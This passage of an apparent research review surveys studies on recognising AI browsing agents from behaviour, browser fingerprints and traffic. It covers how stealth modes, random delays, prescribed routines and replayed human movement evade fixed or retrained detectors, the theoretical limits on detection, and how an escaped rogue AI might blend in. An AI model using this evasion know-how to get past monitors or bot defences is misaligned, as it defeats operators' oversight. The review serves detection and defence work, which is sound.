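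Every agent's pointer jumped straight to whatever the agent clicked, whereas people left a trail of small mouse movements. Typing varied more among the agents. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text, and Claude for Chrome normally filled in fields without keystrokes. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, but much faster and more evenly than people. If Amazon's site records the same events, it might be able to recognise Comet without being given its name, at least in the version that Wang and colleagues tested.

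In one small test, an instruction changed how Claude for Chrome entered text but did not give it a human typing rhythm. The researchers told every agent in the forum task to type its answer and not to paste it. Only Claude changed its method in response, but it pressed keys less than a millisecond apart, which no person could do.

A programmer who sets an agent's typing rhythm doesn't fully control the rhythm a website records. Browser Use's code tells it to wait 18 milliseconds between keys and hold each one for 1 millisecond, but the website recorded average gaps of about 5 milliseconds and holds of about 10. Wang and colleagues think the browser was queueing the keystrokes and processing them in bursts. Someone who edits a harness to change its typing rhythm therefore has to check the timing that the website records.

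Scrolling seems to depend on how the harness shows a page to the model. Some agents jumped directly to the element they needed, which makes sense if they were reading the page's code. Others moved down in steps, as if looking at one screenshot after another. A dependence on the harness is consistent with how poorly Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifiers performed on an unfamiliar one. To change such a cue, a developer might have to change how the agent reads pages, which could affect how well it works.

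The pauses between actions depend more on the model, which has to process the page and choose the next action. Most agents finished a task within three minutes, but Skyvern took up to ten to book a flight. An operator can make an agent wait longer, but speeding it up may require a faster model. Encrypting the traffic does not hide these patterns entirely, because an observer can still see when data moves and how much. Ghaleb mentions AgentPrint, a system that identified agents from encrypted traffic with an F1 of 0.87.

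Wang and colleagues also tested the seven agents against the two AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free service, which fully blocked only Manus. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. FP-Agent recognised all seven. The comparison favours FP-Agent, since it had trained on those agents and Cloudflare's free service probably hadn't, and Cloudflare also sells more advanced protection. Still, the Cloudflare result suggests that an agent could avoid a common defence simply by not identifying itself.

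FP-Agent may also be slow. With behaviour alone, its accuracy kept improving for about three minutes, and most agents had finished the task by then. With browser features as well, its accuracy levelled off after about one minute. A shop that wants to stop a purchase would have to accept a less certain result or rely on information that the browser reveals immediately.

### When a disguise contradicts itself

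*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents, along with older scraping and automation tools, against nine defences on purpose-built websites. Seven of the defences were single measures, such as robots.txt files, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots) and a calculation that the visitor's browser must complete. The other two combined several of these. An agent succeeded if it got through and submitted a form containing a code that the page had just generated.

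OpenClaw passed all nine defences with both models the researchers tried. Claude for Chrome also passed them all with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with Claude Opus 4.5 it found the right place in one CAPTCHA but failed to click it. Some of the defences were weak. Cloudflare's free bot blocking even let through cURL, a basic download tool that identifies itself in its requests, apparently because the researchers connected from a university rather than a known data centre.

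Fayolle and colleagues also gave the agents an alternative prompt telling them to change their behaviour if a site blocked them. This did not improve the overall success rate. One would expect this if the sites were reacting to things the model couldn't change.

An agent that gets past a defence may still be recognisable. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,370 visits to tell the agents, automation tools and human visitors apart.

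| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| How the browser opens an encrypted connection | 45% |
| Internet address and network | 60% |
| Both of these | 81% |
| Browser details, such as screen size and permissions | 93% |
| All of these | 99% |

No defence used all this information the way the classifier did, so an agent could pass every defence and still stand out to the classifier. Internet addresses, near the bottom of Bianco's pyramid of pain, were a weak cue on their own. Browser Use's cloud version connected from 35 networks, mostly through what looked like home connections. Browser details were much more revealing. Skyvern, for example, reported 32 processor cores, and ChatGPT Agent always had the same unusual screen size.

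The human visitors were the researchers themselves, using two Linux laptops. They ran the local agents on the same laptops, so the classifier couldn't separate people from local agents just by recognising the computer. But two laptops cannot represent the variety of computers that people own. The 99% figure therefore shows that these tools differed from one another, and gives very little indication of how many ordinary visitors a website would wrongly flag.

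Two of the agents, Browser Use and Crawl4AI, are marketed with stealth features meant to help them avoid detection. The table shows how many of the nine defences they passed.

| Agent and mode | Defences passed |
|---|---|
| Browser Use in the cloud with Sonnet 4.5, ordinary | 7 |
| Browser Use in the cloud with Sonnet 4.5, stealth | 4 |
| Crawl4AI, ordinary | 5 |
| Crawl4AI, "stealth" | 4 |
| Crawl4AI, "undetected browser" | 6 |

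Stealth mode made Browser Use do worse and had mixed results for Crawl4AI. Browser Use's problem seems to have been its connection, since 98% of its visits in stealth mode came from hosting companies' IP addresses, compared with 2% in ordinary mode. Fayolle and colleagues couldn't tell whether the change was deliberate or a mistake.

A browser exposes related information about itself in several places, so a disguise that changes only one of them creates an inconsistency. Crawl4AI's stealth mode had this problem. Its user-agent string gave an older browser version than the one running, while another part of the browser still showed the real version. Either value would have been normal on its own, but a genuine browser would not show both.

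Suppose 20% of a website's visitors report that they use a Mac, and 60% have a set of fonts that comes only with Windows. Neither fact is unusual alone, but a visitor with both is almost certainly hiding something or using strange software. A detector would catch this only if it compared the two facts. Ten related facts make 45 pairs that a detector could compare, so each false claim gives it several more chances to find a contradiction. Spammers had the same problem with the stray punctuation in their messages.

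Contradictions also occur when an agent isn't trying to hide. Wang and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with the keyboard shortcut used on Windows and Linux. In their experiment, Skyvern reported the same screen size and time zone whichever computer it was on, which made it distinguishable from the other agents. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome shared browser fingerprints because they reported the computer's actual details.

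The two agents that passed every defence, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, had less need to make false claims because they ran in an ordinary copy of Chrome on a local machine. They opened encrypted connections in the same ways as the researchers' own browsers. Fayolle and colleagues conclude that local agents are much harder to identify than those in the cloud. An operator with one computer can run an agent locally for almost nothing. Someone who wants to run thousands would need thousands of plausible computers and connections, or would have to fake them consistently in every detail. Each agent also needs a full browser and an advanced model. Fayolle and colleagues say this expense currently limits large-scale use to operators with plenty of money, though they expect the cost to fall.

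## Altered behaviour against fixed and retrained detectors

An operator who disguises an agent can test the disguise only against detectors that already exist. The website can later collect sessions from the disguised agent and retrain its detector on them. Whether the disguise was worthwhile depends on how well it works both before and after retraining.

### Why one test is not enough

Testing an agent's altered behaviour against a fixed detector measures how well the disguise works before the detector is retrained. Retraining the detector on the altered behaviour then tests whether the disguise removed the information that identified the agent or only changed its form.

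Suppose a website tells two models apart by how long they pause before each action. Model A pauses for 3 seconds on average and model B for 5. If both operators add 2 seconds to every pause, the averages become 5 and 7, and a fixed detector trained on the original pauses mistakes A for B. A detector retrained on the new pauses separates the models as well as before.

Random delays make detection harder because they cause the two models' pauses to overlap more. If the models' average pauses differ by 2 seconds and the added delays have a standard deviation of 3 seconds, a single pause gives little evidence of which model is acting. But the standard deviation of the average of n pauses is only about 3/√n seconds, or 0.3 seconds after 100 actions, so a retrained detector can tell the models apart if the visit is long enough.

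Testing only a fixed detector favours the evader, because the defender cannot react. Retraining the detector in a laboratory gives the defender an advantage, because the researchers supply correctly labelled examples of the disguise the detector will face, whereas a real defender has to find those examples first.

Retraining doesn't always fully restore a detector's performance, even with good examples. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that identify internet-connected devices from patterns in their encrypted traffic. A disguise that added 5% to 7% to the traffic lowered the detectors' average macro F1 by 13% to 23%. Detectors trained on disguised traffic recovered much of the loss on two datasets, but a substantial gap remained on the third.

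### Random delays and a prescribed routine

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested browsing agents against both fixed and retrained detectors. They had 14 models attempt the same 1,050 tasks in the same harness. The tasks were two sets of questions to answer from Wikipedia and two sets of products to find on Amazon. A script in the page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes, and a classifier used 41 measurements of each session to identify the model.

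The paper's headline figure, an F1 of 96%, is for the most recognisable model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. Across all 14 models, the classifier was usually right but made far more mistakes, with a macro F1 between 73% and 79%. Guessing would score about 7%.

Lugoloobi and colleagues regard the website as the attacker, because a site that knows which model is visiting could serve a page designed to exploit that model's weaknesses. They therefore describe altered behaviour as a defence, but the experiment would be the same if the agent were regarded as the attacker.

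The most informative measurements were of timing, such as how long an agent waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. Adding random delays sharply lowered the fixed detector's macro F1, and longer delays lowered it further. Retraining on delayed sessions recovered most of the loss on all four sets of tasks. The retrained detector relied more on the agents' actions, including where they clicked, how often they clicked links and which kinds of key they pressed.

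The other disguise was an instruction telling every agent to search for and compare products in the same way, following one routine. The researchers tested this on one set of shopping tasks with four models, so guessing would score about 0.25.

| Detector trained on | Macro F1, ordinary sessions | Macro F1, sessions with the routine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Sessions with the routine | Not reported | 0.955 |
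| Half of each | 0.889 | 0.910 |

The routine, a paragraph of instructions, removed about 70% of the fixed detector's advantage over guessing. But the retrained detector did slightly better than the original had done on ordinary sessions, possibly because the routine made each model's own sessions more alike without making the models resemble one another.

Training a detector on half of each kind of session, ordinary and altered, lowered its score on ordinary sessions by only 0.028, so a website can prepare for both with little loss. Lugoloobi and colleagues think a routine might still help an operator who kept it private or changed it over time, because the website would need more data to keep up. The routine also works only if the models follow the instruction.

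More capable models were not harder to recognise. Across the 14 models, the correlation between identifiability and accuracy on one set of questions was 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions correctly and was moderately recognisable, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered 3% correctly and was among the easiest to recognise. None of these models was trying to disguise its behaviour, so the result doesn't show how well a capable model could do so.

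### Where recognition breaks down

Several results in the same study favour the evader. The table compares detectors not trained on the changed condition with detectors trained on both conditions.

| What changed | Macro F1, not in training | Macro F1, both in training | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness (6 models) | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.74 to 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Set of tasks on the same website (14 models) | 0.41 to 0.56 | 0.71 to 0.81 | 0.07 |
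| Website (14 models) | 0.26 to 0.30 | Not reported | 0.07 |
| Software that runs the model (3 models) | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.33 |

Changing the harness defeated the fixed detector more completely than the prescribed routine did, although nobody intended the change as a disguise. Detectors trained and tested on the same harness scored between 0.80 and 0.83, so training on both harnesses recovered nearly all of the lost performance. But this training requires the website to have labelled sessions from each harness. It can collect them for public software but has no obvious way to collect them for software it can't obtain.

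Detection also takes more work because detectors may need training on each website. One trained on Wikipedia was of little use on Amazon, and vice versa. A small shop therefore can't simply reuse a larger shop's detector, and would have to collect sessions on its own pages.

Changing the software that runs the model had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the timings reflect a company's model more than its servers. But the test covered only three models, and the researchers did not vary the type or location of the hardware, either of which could alter the timings.

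Detectors can also fail on models that were missing from their training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model at a time and checking whether the detector could tell that model's sessions from those of the models it was trained on. The AUROC was above 0.60 for most models, and the highest was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognise when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, the AUROC was only 0.38 on one set of shopping tasks, which is worse than guessing.

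Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a website could respond to an unfamiliar agent by collecting sessions from it and adding it to the detector. That would be straightforward for a newly announced model, because the site can test it. If nobody announces the change, the site has to rely on the detector to flag it, and at these scores the detector would often miss it.

Recognition also takes time. The next table shows the average macro F1 over the four sets of tasks when the detector used only the start of each session.

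| Events observed | Macro F1 | Models with an F1 of at least 0.5 (average, out of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 13 |
| Whole session | 0.75 | 13.8 |

A single key press can count as an event, so typing one search query may produce 20 events. But an agent that opens a page, reads it and leaves may be gone before the website's detector produces a useful result.

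Other cues can fill part of this gap. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined behaviour with the way a visitor's browser opens connections and words its requests. After three requests for pages or files, their classifier separated six agents, human visitors and three ordinary web crawlers with a macro F1 above 0.6. The connection and the requests were the most informative cues early in a visit. Behaviour became more useful as the visit went on, and over a complete visit it identified every agent. However, the study had only about 30 sessions for each kind of visitor, all on one test website.

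### Replayed human movement

Lugoloobi and colleagues included no people in their data, but a shop or ticket seller usually must first separate agents from people. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to sort visitors into people, scripted bots and AI agents, then tried to get disguised agents past them.

The agent was Claude, operating Chrome through Playwright, a common program for automating browsers. Its ten tasks included filling in forms, logging in and reading several pages. The researchers took the human sessions from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs and simulated the bot sessions. They tested five levels of disguise.

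| Level | Sessions | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,025 | 100% |
| Rule-based | 150 | 100% |
| Movement generated by a neural network | 300 | 100% |
| Refined version of the generated movement | 300 | 100% |
| Replayed human movement | 524 | 100% |

The fixed detectors, which had not trained on any disguised sessions, still caught all 2,299 sessions. All three kinds of classifier the researchers tried gave this result.

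This looks very different from the sharp falls that Lugoloobi and colleagues found, probably because the disguises changed the pointer's path and timing, while the detectors relied mainly on the absence of the raw pointer and scroll-wheel events that a physical mouse produces. Playwright does not generate the same stream of events, so when it replayed a human path, the path was realistic but the events were still missing.

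Choudhary and colleagues expected to find traces of the model's reasoning, because a language model pauses to work out what to do and then acts in a burst. They designed four measurements to capture this rhythm, but removing all four did not change how many agents the detectors caught. They conclude that they were detecting browser automation and not the model's reasoning. A simple script that used the same software might therefore look much like an agent to the detectors.

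The signal was also hard to remove one piece at a time. The researchers could discard 15 of their 17 behavioural measurements, one after another, without missing an agent. (Seven simpler yes-or-no indicators, which they describe as easy to fake, stayed in the detector throughout that test.)

Agents did much better against detectors trained only on people and bots. Without any disguise, they passed as human in 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of sessions against three such detectors, although a fourth caught them all. Choudhary and colleagues attribute these misses to the lack of a third category for agents, but the lack of agents in the training data probably mattered more. The detectors with a third category were also trained on examples of agents, and the researchers acknowledge that a two-category detector would catch agents if they were labelled as bots in training.

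The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the 1,025 undisguised sessions include those that the detectors trained on. Only the 1,274 disguised sessions are a real test. The detectors missed none of them, so the true miss rate for sessions like these is probably below about 0.24%. The paper gives a much tighter limit because it counts each session ten times, once for each repetition of the training.

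All of those sessions also came from one model using one kind of automation. Choudhary and colleagues expect similar software to leave similar traces but have not tested this. They say agents controlled in other ways would probably need different detectors.

The human sessions were also not fully comparable with the agents' sessions. People solving CAPTCHAs use only the mouse, while the agents typed, scrolled and moved between pages. The detectors still caught every agent after the researchers removed every measurement tied to the task. However, the human sessions also came from a different recording system, which sampled the pointer at regular intervals. The researchers converted pointer paths to a common rate, but some of the difference between people and agents could still come from the recording. This would also affect the replayed movement, which they recorded in the same way as the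 agents' other sessions.

The study also cannot show how often a website would turn away real customers, because each test set contained only about 154 human sessions. A detector that flags none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 1%, and so wrongly flag 10,000 of every million visits by people.

Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, had twelve volunteers, several scripts and three agents do the same shopping tasks on a test website. Some scripts posed as people and others as agents. They trained four classifiers on two tasks and tested them on a third with the same software, so the classifiers had already seen examples of the disguises. None of the 576 automated visits in the tests passed for human. Two of the classifiers mistook 46 or 47 of the 360 script visits for agent visits, which fits the idea that such detectors partly recognise the automation software. The test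 data included only four people, so the study can't show how many ordinary visitors a website would flag.

None of these experiments let both sides keep adapting. Choudhary and colleagues used only fixed detectors, Xu and Li gave their classifiers the disguises in advance, and Lugoloobi and colleagues tested their retrained detectors on the same disguise the detectors had just learned. Spammers in the earlier simulations dropped a disguise when it stopped working and returned to it later, and agent operators could do the same.

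### What each side spent

The two main studies give some idea of what a round of this contest costs.

| | Evader | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Getting started | Delays: a small change to the harness. Routine: a paragraph of instructions. Replay: public recordings of human movement and software to use them | Lugoloobi and colleagues: about three days of collection and $2,890 in model fees. Choudhary and colleagues: 1,025 agent sessions and free human data |
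| After the other side responds | Not tested | About 3 seconds of computing, plus newly labelled sessions |
| On every visit | Extra waiting for delays; almost nothing for the routine | Running a script in the page |
| Harm to one's own purpose | Not measured | Not measured on ordinary visitors |

The $2,890 covered the five models that the researchers used through commercial services, which ran 1,050 tasks each at about 55 cents a session. The other nine models ran on the researchers' own machine, which had two expensive graphics processors.

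A website could retrain its detector on fewer sessions. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that fewer than a third of the training sessions were enough to come close to the best scores. For most of their task sets, this means under 50 sessions per model, or less than $28 at 55 cents each. Collecting new sessions for 14 models after operators adopt a new disguise would cost perhaps $400, and fitting the new classifier would then take about 3 seconds.

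A large shop can easily afford $400, but writing a paragraph of instructions costs even less, so the evader has the financial advantage in each round. If a hundred operators share a routine, however, the website pays $400 once and all hundred need a new routine.

Delaying each of 50 actions by a second adds less than a minute to a visit, which hardly matters when comparing washing machines but could mean missing out on concert tickets. Neither study measured whether the disguises made the agents worse at their tasks. Worse performance could be the largest downside for the evader, so the claim that these disguises have little downside rests on an untested assumption.

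Kang and colleagues estimate how hard each signal is for an evader to imitate, using reasoning instead of experiment. They rate the way a browser opens an encrypted connection as the hardest, followed by human behaviour. They consider timing and the wording of requests moderately hard. Xu and Li, by contrast, call timing between requests an unreliable cue because it is easy to alter. The experiment with random delays partly supports both views, since the delays were easy to add but had little lasting effect on a detector that could retrain.

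Ranking encrypted connections first is harder to defend. Changing how an agent opens them may well be difficult, but some operators may not need to. Xu and Li found that several of the automated visitors in their test opened encrypted connections in the same way as an ordinary copy of Chrome, so this cue could not distinguish those visitors from people using Chrome.

### Who labels the disguised sessions

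Retraining takes seconds only when labelled examples already exist. The researchers had them because they ran the agents themselves. Fayolle and colleagues similarly sent six known agents to websites built for the purpose. A shop can collect examples the same way from any agent it can buy or download, even if the agent comes with a disguise.

Defenders can also buy examples from the evaders. Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FP-Inconsistent*, bought visits from 20 services that sell fake website traffic and advertise it as realistic. They gave each service a different secret address on their test site, so they knew which service had sent each visit. In three months they received 507,080 requests. Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, caught 55% and 47% of them, respectively.

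The purchase solved a problem with an earlier study, which had analysed 36 billion requests but used a commercial detector's verdicts as its labels. Any bot that fooled the detector was labelled as a person, so the data could not show which bots had evaded it. A website that retrains on its own detector's verdicts has the same problem, because each disguised agent that evades detection trains the new detector to classify such agents as human.

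With reliable labels, Venugopalan and colleagues could look for contradictions in what the bots' browsers reported. The resulting rules reduced evasion of DataDome by 48% and of BotD by 45%, but they also flagged about 3.2% of real users. A site could use the rules to decide whom to check further, but blocking everyone they flagged would turn away many real users.

DataDome missed under 3% of the requests from one service and 97% of those from another. Training a detector on examples from a few services may therefore do little to help it detect the rest, much as Lotto and colleagues found with programs that generate typing.

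Buying examples works because the sellers need customers and can't easily tell a researcher from a fraudster. If an operator builds a disguise for private use, the website can't buy examples of it and has to find and identify the disguised sessions in its ordinary traffic.

Malware researchers have an established way to retrain detectors. According to *Trident* (2026), a paper on detecting malware with language models, experts periodically label new samples, add them to the training data and retrain the classifier. Labelling is harder for a website, because an analyst can run a suspicious file as often as necessary, while a website has only the record of a finished visit and may never learn who or what was behind it.

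Xu and Li point out that reliable detection needs large and varied data, which may favour companies that see traffic from many websites. Such a company might notice an odd pattern that appears only twice on each of a thousand sites. But the poor results across websites suggest that it couldn't apply what it learned on one site to another. It would have to combine data from many sites, which Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test, as they combined different tasks only within a single site.

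A company that monitors its own agents needs labels for misconduct rather than identity. Experts can't read every session, so they need a way to choose which to label. *Trident* notes that malware researchers often pick the samples that look least like the training data. This works only if the detector can recognise unfamiliar samples, so a session disguised as an ordinary one would probably never reach an expert.

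## When altered behaviour looks ordinary

The disguises in these experiments usually left traces that a retrained detector could find. A perfect disguise would make the agent's sessions match those of innocent visitors in everything the monitor records. None of the disguises was that good, but mathematical results describe how well any detector can do as the two kinds of session become more alike.

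### The best any detector can do

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources of behaviour are. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest gap between the probabilities of the same event under the two sources:

TV(M, H) = max over all events E of |P_M(E) − P_H(E)|

Here M could be an agent, H the innocent people who visit a website, and E anything the site can observe in a session. Suppose 60% of the agent's sessions and 50% of people's sessions begin with a long pause, and no other event has a larger gap. Then TV is 0.1. At a TV of 0, nobody could use the sessions to distinguish the agent from people, and at a TV of 1, a good enough detector would never confuse them.

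Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector obeys

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The proof was written for text, but it works for any two sources. A detector raising an alarm is an event, so its probabilities under the two sources can differ by at most TV. That difference is recall minus the false-positive rate, so recall can be at most the false-positive rate plus TV. AUROC is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, and averaging the highest possible recall gives the formula.

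| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

A TV of 0.1 therefore limits AUROC to 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. The last column matters more when true cases are rare. A review team that can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 0.02%, as in the earlier base-rate example, would catch at most about 10% of cases at the same TV.

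Whether agents can get this close to people is a separate question. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced language models produce more human-like text. They found this pattern in small artificial languages and in four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. But because the true TV of long texts is extremely hard to estimate, they had to simplify the text drastically by sorting the whole vocabulary into five groups. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested undisguised agents and found that more capable models were no harder to recognise.

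TV also depends on what the monitor records. The replayed human movement in Choudhary and colleagues' test might have evaded a monitor that recorded only the pointer's path, but detectors that also recorded raw mouse events still caught it. Recording more data can never lower TV, so a defender facing a well-disguised agent may gain more from adding a new kind of measurement than from improving the classifier.

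### Watching for longer

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound is too pessimistic in practice, because a monitor often sees more than one sample. A social network, for example, can read many posts from an account before deciding whether a bot runs it. They showed that if TV is above 0, the best possible detector can get as close to an AUROC of 1 as anyone wants, given enough samples. The number it needs is on the order of

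(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC)),

so halving TV roughly quadruples it.

Suppose the website in the earlier example records only whether each session begins with a long pause. The next table shows roughly how well it could tell the agent from a person after different numbers of sessions.

| Sessions observed | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 25 | 0.76 | 9% |
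| 100 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 95% |

(One session gives 0.55 instead of 0.595 because the bound is a ceiling, and a single yes-or-no cue doesn't reach it.)

This calculation, like the main theorem, assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same unchanging source. Actions within a session often aren't independent. One slow page may delay the next ten clicks, and the site then learns little more from those ten delays than it would from one. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent samples, but the detector needs more of them. How many more depends on how many samples are linked and how strongly. An agent whose behaviour changes from week to week would violate the assumption of an unchanging source.

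The site must also be able to link all 400 sessions to the same visitor. The best possible detector uses the exact probability of each behaviour for people and for the agent, whereas a real one has to estimate these probabilities from examples.

Experiments support the general point. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their classifiers improved as they saw more of each session. When Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple text classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. That gain is surprisingly large, because a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81 if the classifier's scores followed a bell curve. The way Chakraborty and colleagues built the pairs may have helped too.

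Longer observation is more useful for recognising an agent than for recognising misconduct. A website can compare hundreds of sessions from an agent that shops there every day, but if a model copies a customer database once, its monitor has only that theft to observe.

### An agent and its twin

More observations don't help at all if TV is exactly 0. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that something close to this is common on company computers. They wanted to find AI agents that employees run without the approval of the IT department. Their argument goes as follows:

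1. What a detector can observe about a program is either behaviour or identity. Behaviour includes which other programs it starts and when it opens connections. Identity includes the program's name, its publisher and the service it connects to.
2. A purely behavioural detector bases its verdict on behaviour alone.
3. An agent can have a "behavioural twin", a harmless program that behaves identically but has a different identity. For example, an agent might repeatedly contact an AI service and run commands, while an ordinary script does the same with an online catalogue of software.
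4. The detector must therefore give both programs the same verdict.
5. So it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script.

Canale and Soulis call this trivial, and the logic is hard to dispute. The third step matters most, because the argument has practical consequences only if agents have twins, or near-twins, among the programs people actually use.

They tested two simple behavioural rules. One flagged any program that was written in a language such as Python, had an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell (a program that runs typed commands). The other applied the same test to programs in any language. They compared both rules with their own Agent Detector, which also checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service.

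| Detector | Agents detected (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for certain languages | 9 | 4 |
| Rule for all programs | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both rules inevitably flagged all three twins, since Canale and Soulis built the twins to match. The fourth harmless program, npm install, is better evidence because it is a command that programmers use every day to download packages. On the test computer, the broader rule also flagged the code editor VS Code and the part of Windows that displays the desktop. So ordinary software can look enough like an agent to trigger a crude rule.

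The rules were very crude, though. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that real agents and real scripts still differ in ways a better behavioural detector could use. For instance, an AI service streams its answer in small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command when the answer ends. They leave testing a detector that looks for such patterns to later work, but AgentPrint's success in identifying agents from encrypted traffic suggests that one could work.

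Agent Detector's perfect score also overstates its reliability. The test used synthetic agents on one computer, and Canale and Soulis had already used some of the same test cases to correct earlier mistakes. An agent counted as detected if the detector found it in most of five runs, and the detector found two agents in only three of their five runs. It also scanned each agent seconds after the agent started. For several AI services, it could identify a connection only during the first few minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss even a long connection. The detector found an agent that connected intermittently in 15 of 40 scans run at random times.

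The detector also depends on a list of 184 entries for known AI services, and it missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted service. Defenders can therefore use identity to separate twins that they can't separate by behaviour, but only if they can establish that identity reliably.

A harmful agent may look like a program doing an authorised job. An agent stealing a customer database and a backup program both read the whole database and send a copy elsewhere. They differ in who authorised the copy and where it goes. A monitor that records the destination and compares it with a list of approved ones can distinguish them, even if every other step is the same. The stealing agent can easily imitate the backup's timing and volume, but it can't complete the theft if it sends the copy only to the company's own backup server.

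### Imitating a whole system

Matching a harmless program in one respect is much easier than matching it in all of them. In *The Parrot is Dead* (2013), Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov studied this in software for getting around internet censorship. Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, produces recognisable traffic that governments can block. Developers had therefore built systems to disguise this traffic as something a censor would be reluctant to block, such as Skype calls.

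The researchers listed what a complete imitation would have to reproduce:

- the main connection and every side connection that normally accompanies it;
- the way these connections affect one another;
- reactions to errors and to a poor network;
- the habits of typical users, including how many calls they make;
- the quirks and bugs of one particular version of the software.

The three systems examined failed many of these requirements. Two of them, SkypeMorph and StegoTorus, copied the packet sizes and timing of a Skype video call but left out the separate control connection that accompanies every real call. A censor could recognise a single imitated call by this missing connection, using equipment no more powerful than a local router.

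Adding a fake control connection would not have solved the problem. When the researchers dropped a few packets from a genuine call, activity on its control connection jumped. A fake connection would have to react the same way to dropped packets and to everything else that could go wrong.

An example using TV shows why such relationships matter. Suppose that in genuine calls the network loses data in 10% of minutes, and a burst of control traffic occurs in exactly those minutes. An imitation has losses and bursts equally often, but at unrelated times. TV is 0 if a censor looks at either feature alone, but 0.18 if the censor looks at both together. If the censor causes the loss, every genuine call produces a burst while only 10% of imitations do so by chance, and TV rises to 0.9. A defender who can provoke a reaction may therefore need only one or two observations where a passive one would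 need many.

Houmansadr and colleagues concluded that imitation is a "fundamentally flawed approach", and that a partial imitation can be worse than none. Recognising ordinary Tor traffic took fairly sophisticated analysis, whereas a poor copy of Skype could be recognised from a single connection. Similarly, Browser Use's stealth mode passed fewer defences than its ordinary mode. Three early systems can't prove that every imitation must fail, but they do show that an imitation has to meet many requirements, while a censor needs to find only a few mistakes.

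The researchers suggested running the real software and hiding the data inside it. Kadianakis (2013), in *Research paper "The Parrot is Dead"*, a message to a Tor mailing list, likewise proposed using a real browser and web server instead of imitations.

Many AI agents, including OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, already run in a genuine browser. The browser's connections, errors and bugs are real, so the operator no longer has to imitate most of the items listed above, but still has to imitate the person using the browser. A website can also look for relationships in the visitor's behaviour, such as between what appears on the page and how the pointer moves, and it can change the page to see how the visitor reacts. CAPTCHAs are a crude version of this, and some agents already pass them.

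### What specialists expect

Few experiments have yet tested agents that deliberately try to look ordinary, so the judgement of people who defend computer systems is a useful supplement. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists about whether outsiders could detect an AI system that had escaped human control. The specialists' backgrounds included cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source investigation (research using publicly available information).

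Three of the interviews dealt with behavioural signatures, and all three specialists doubted that timing would be reliable. For years, attackers had added random variation to their timing and defenders had tried to spot the method that produced it. One specialist pointed out that an agent working through a long task in ordinary steps could naturally keep a human pace, so there might be nothing to disguise.

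All three had more faith in evidence from what an agent produces. They expected a rogue agent to do far more than its task required, such as disguising a whole body of code where a human attacker would alter one function. They also thought it might use extremely sophisticated methods against a trivial target. This is plausible, but harmless agents can be over-thorough too, so such excess might show that an agent did the work without showing that it did anything wrong.

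The specialists disagreed about anomaly detection. One of the three considered it the best available approach to threats that nobody has seen before, but accepted that an advanced agent could blend in. A security engineer interviewed for another part of the study said of years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that", and had found that human-written descriptions of known threats worked better. But such descriptions can't cover the first case of a new threat, so the two views conflict less than they seem to.

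A software engineer argued that trying to tell agents from people by their technical traces would be futile, because both increasingly use the same devices and browsers. Instead, the engineer recommended applying the same security rules to both and checking whether the results of their work are harmful.

Another interviewee preferred to watch for connections to the companies that run advanced AI models. This checks identity, much as Agent Detector does, and has similar limits. So many programs now use these services legitimately that a connection proves little, and an agent running a model on its owner's hardware makes no such connection.

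These are opinions about a situation none of the specialists had seen. Bollinger and colleagues found no confirmed case of a fully autonomous AI carrying out a rogue attack, and they describe their framework as untested. One interviewee said that company security teams don't usually record whether an attack involved AI, so evidence could build up slowly even if such attacks occur.

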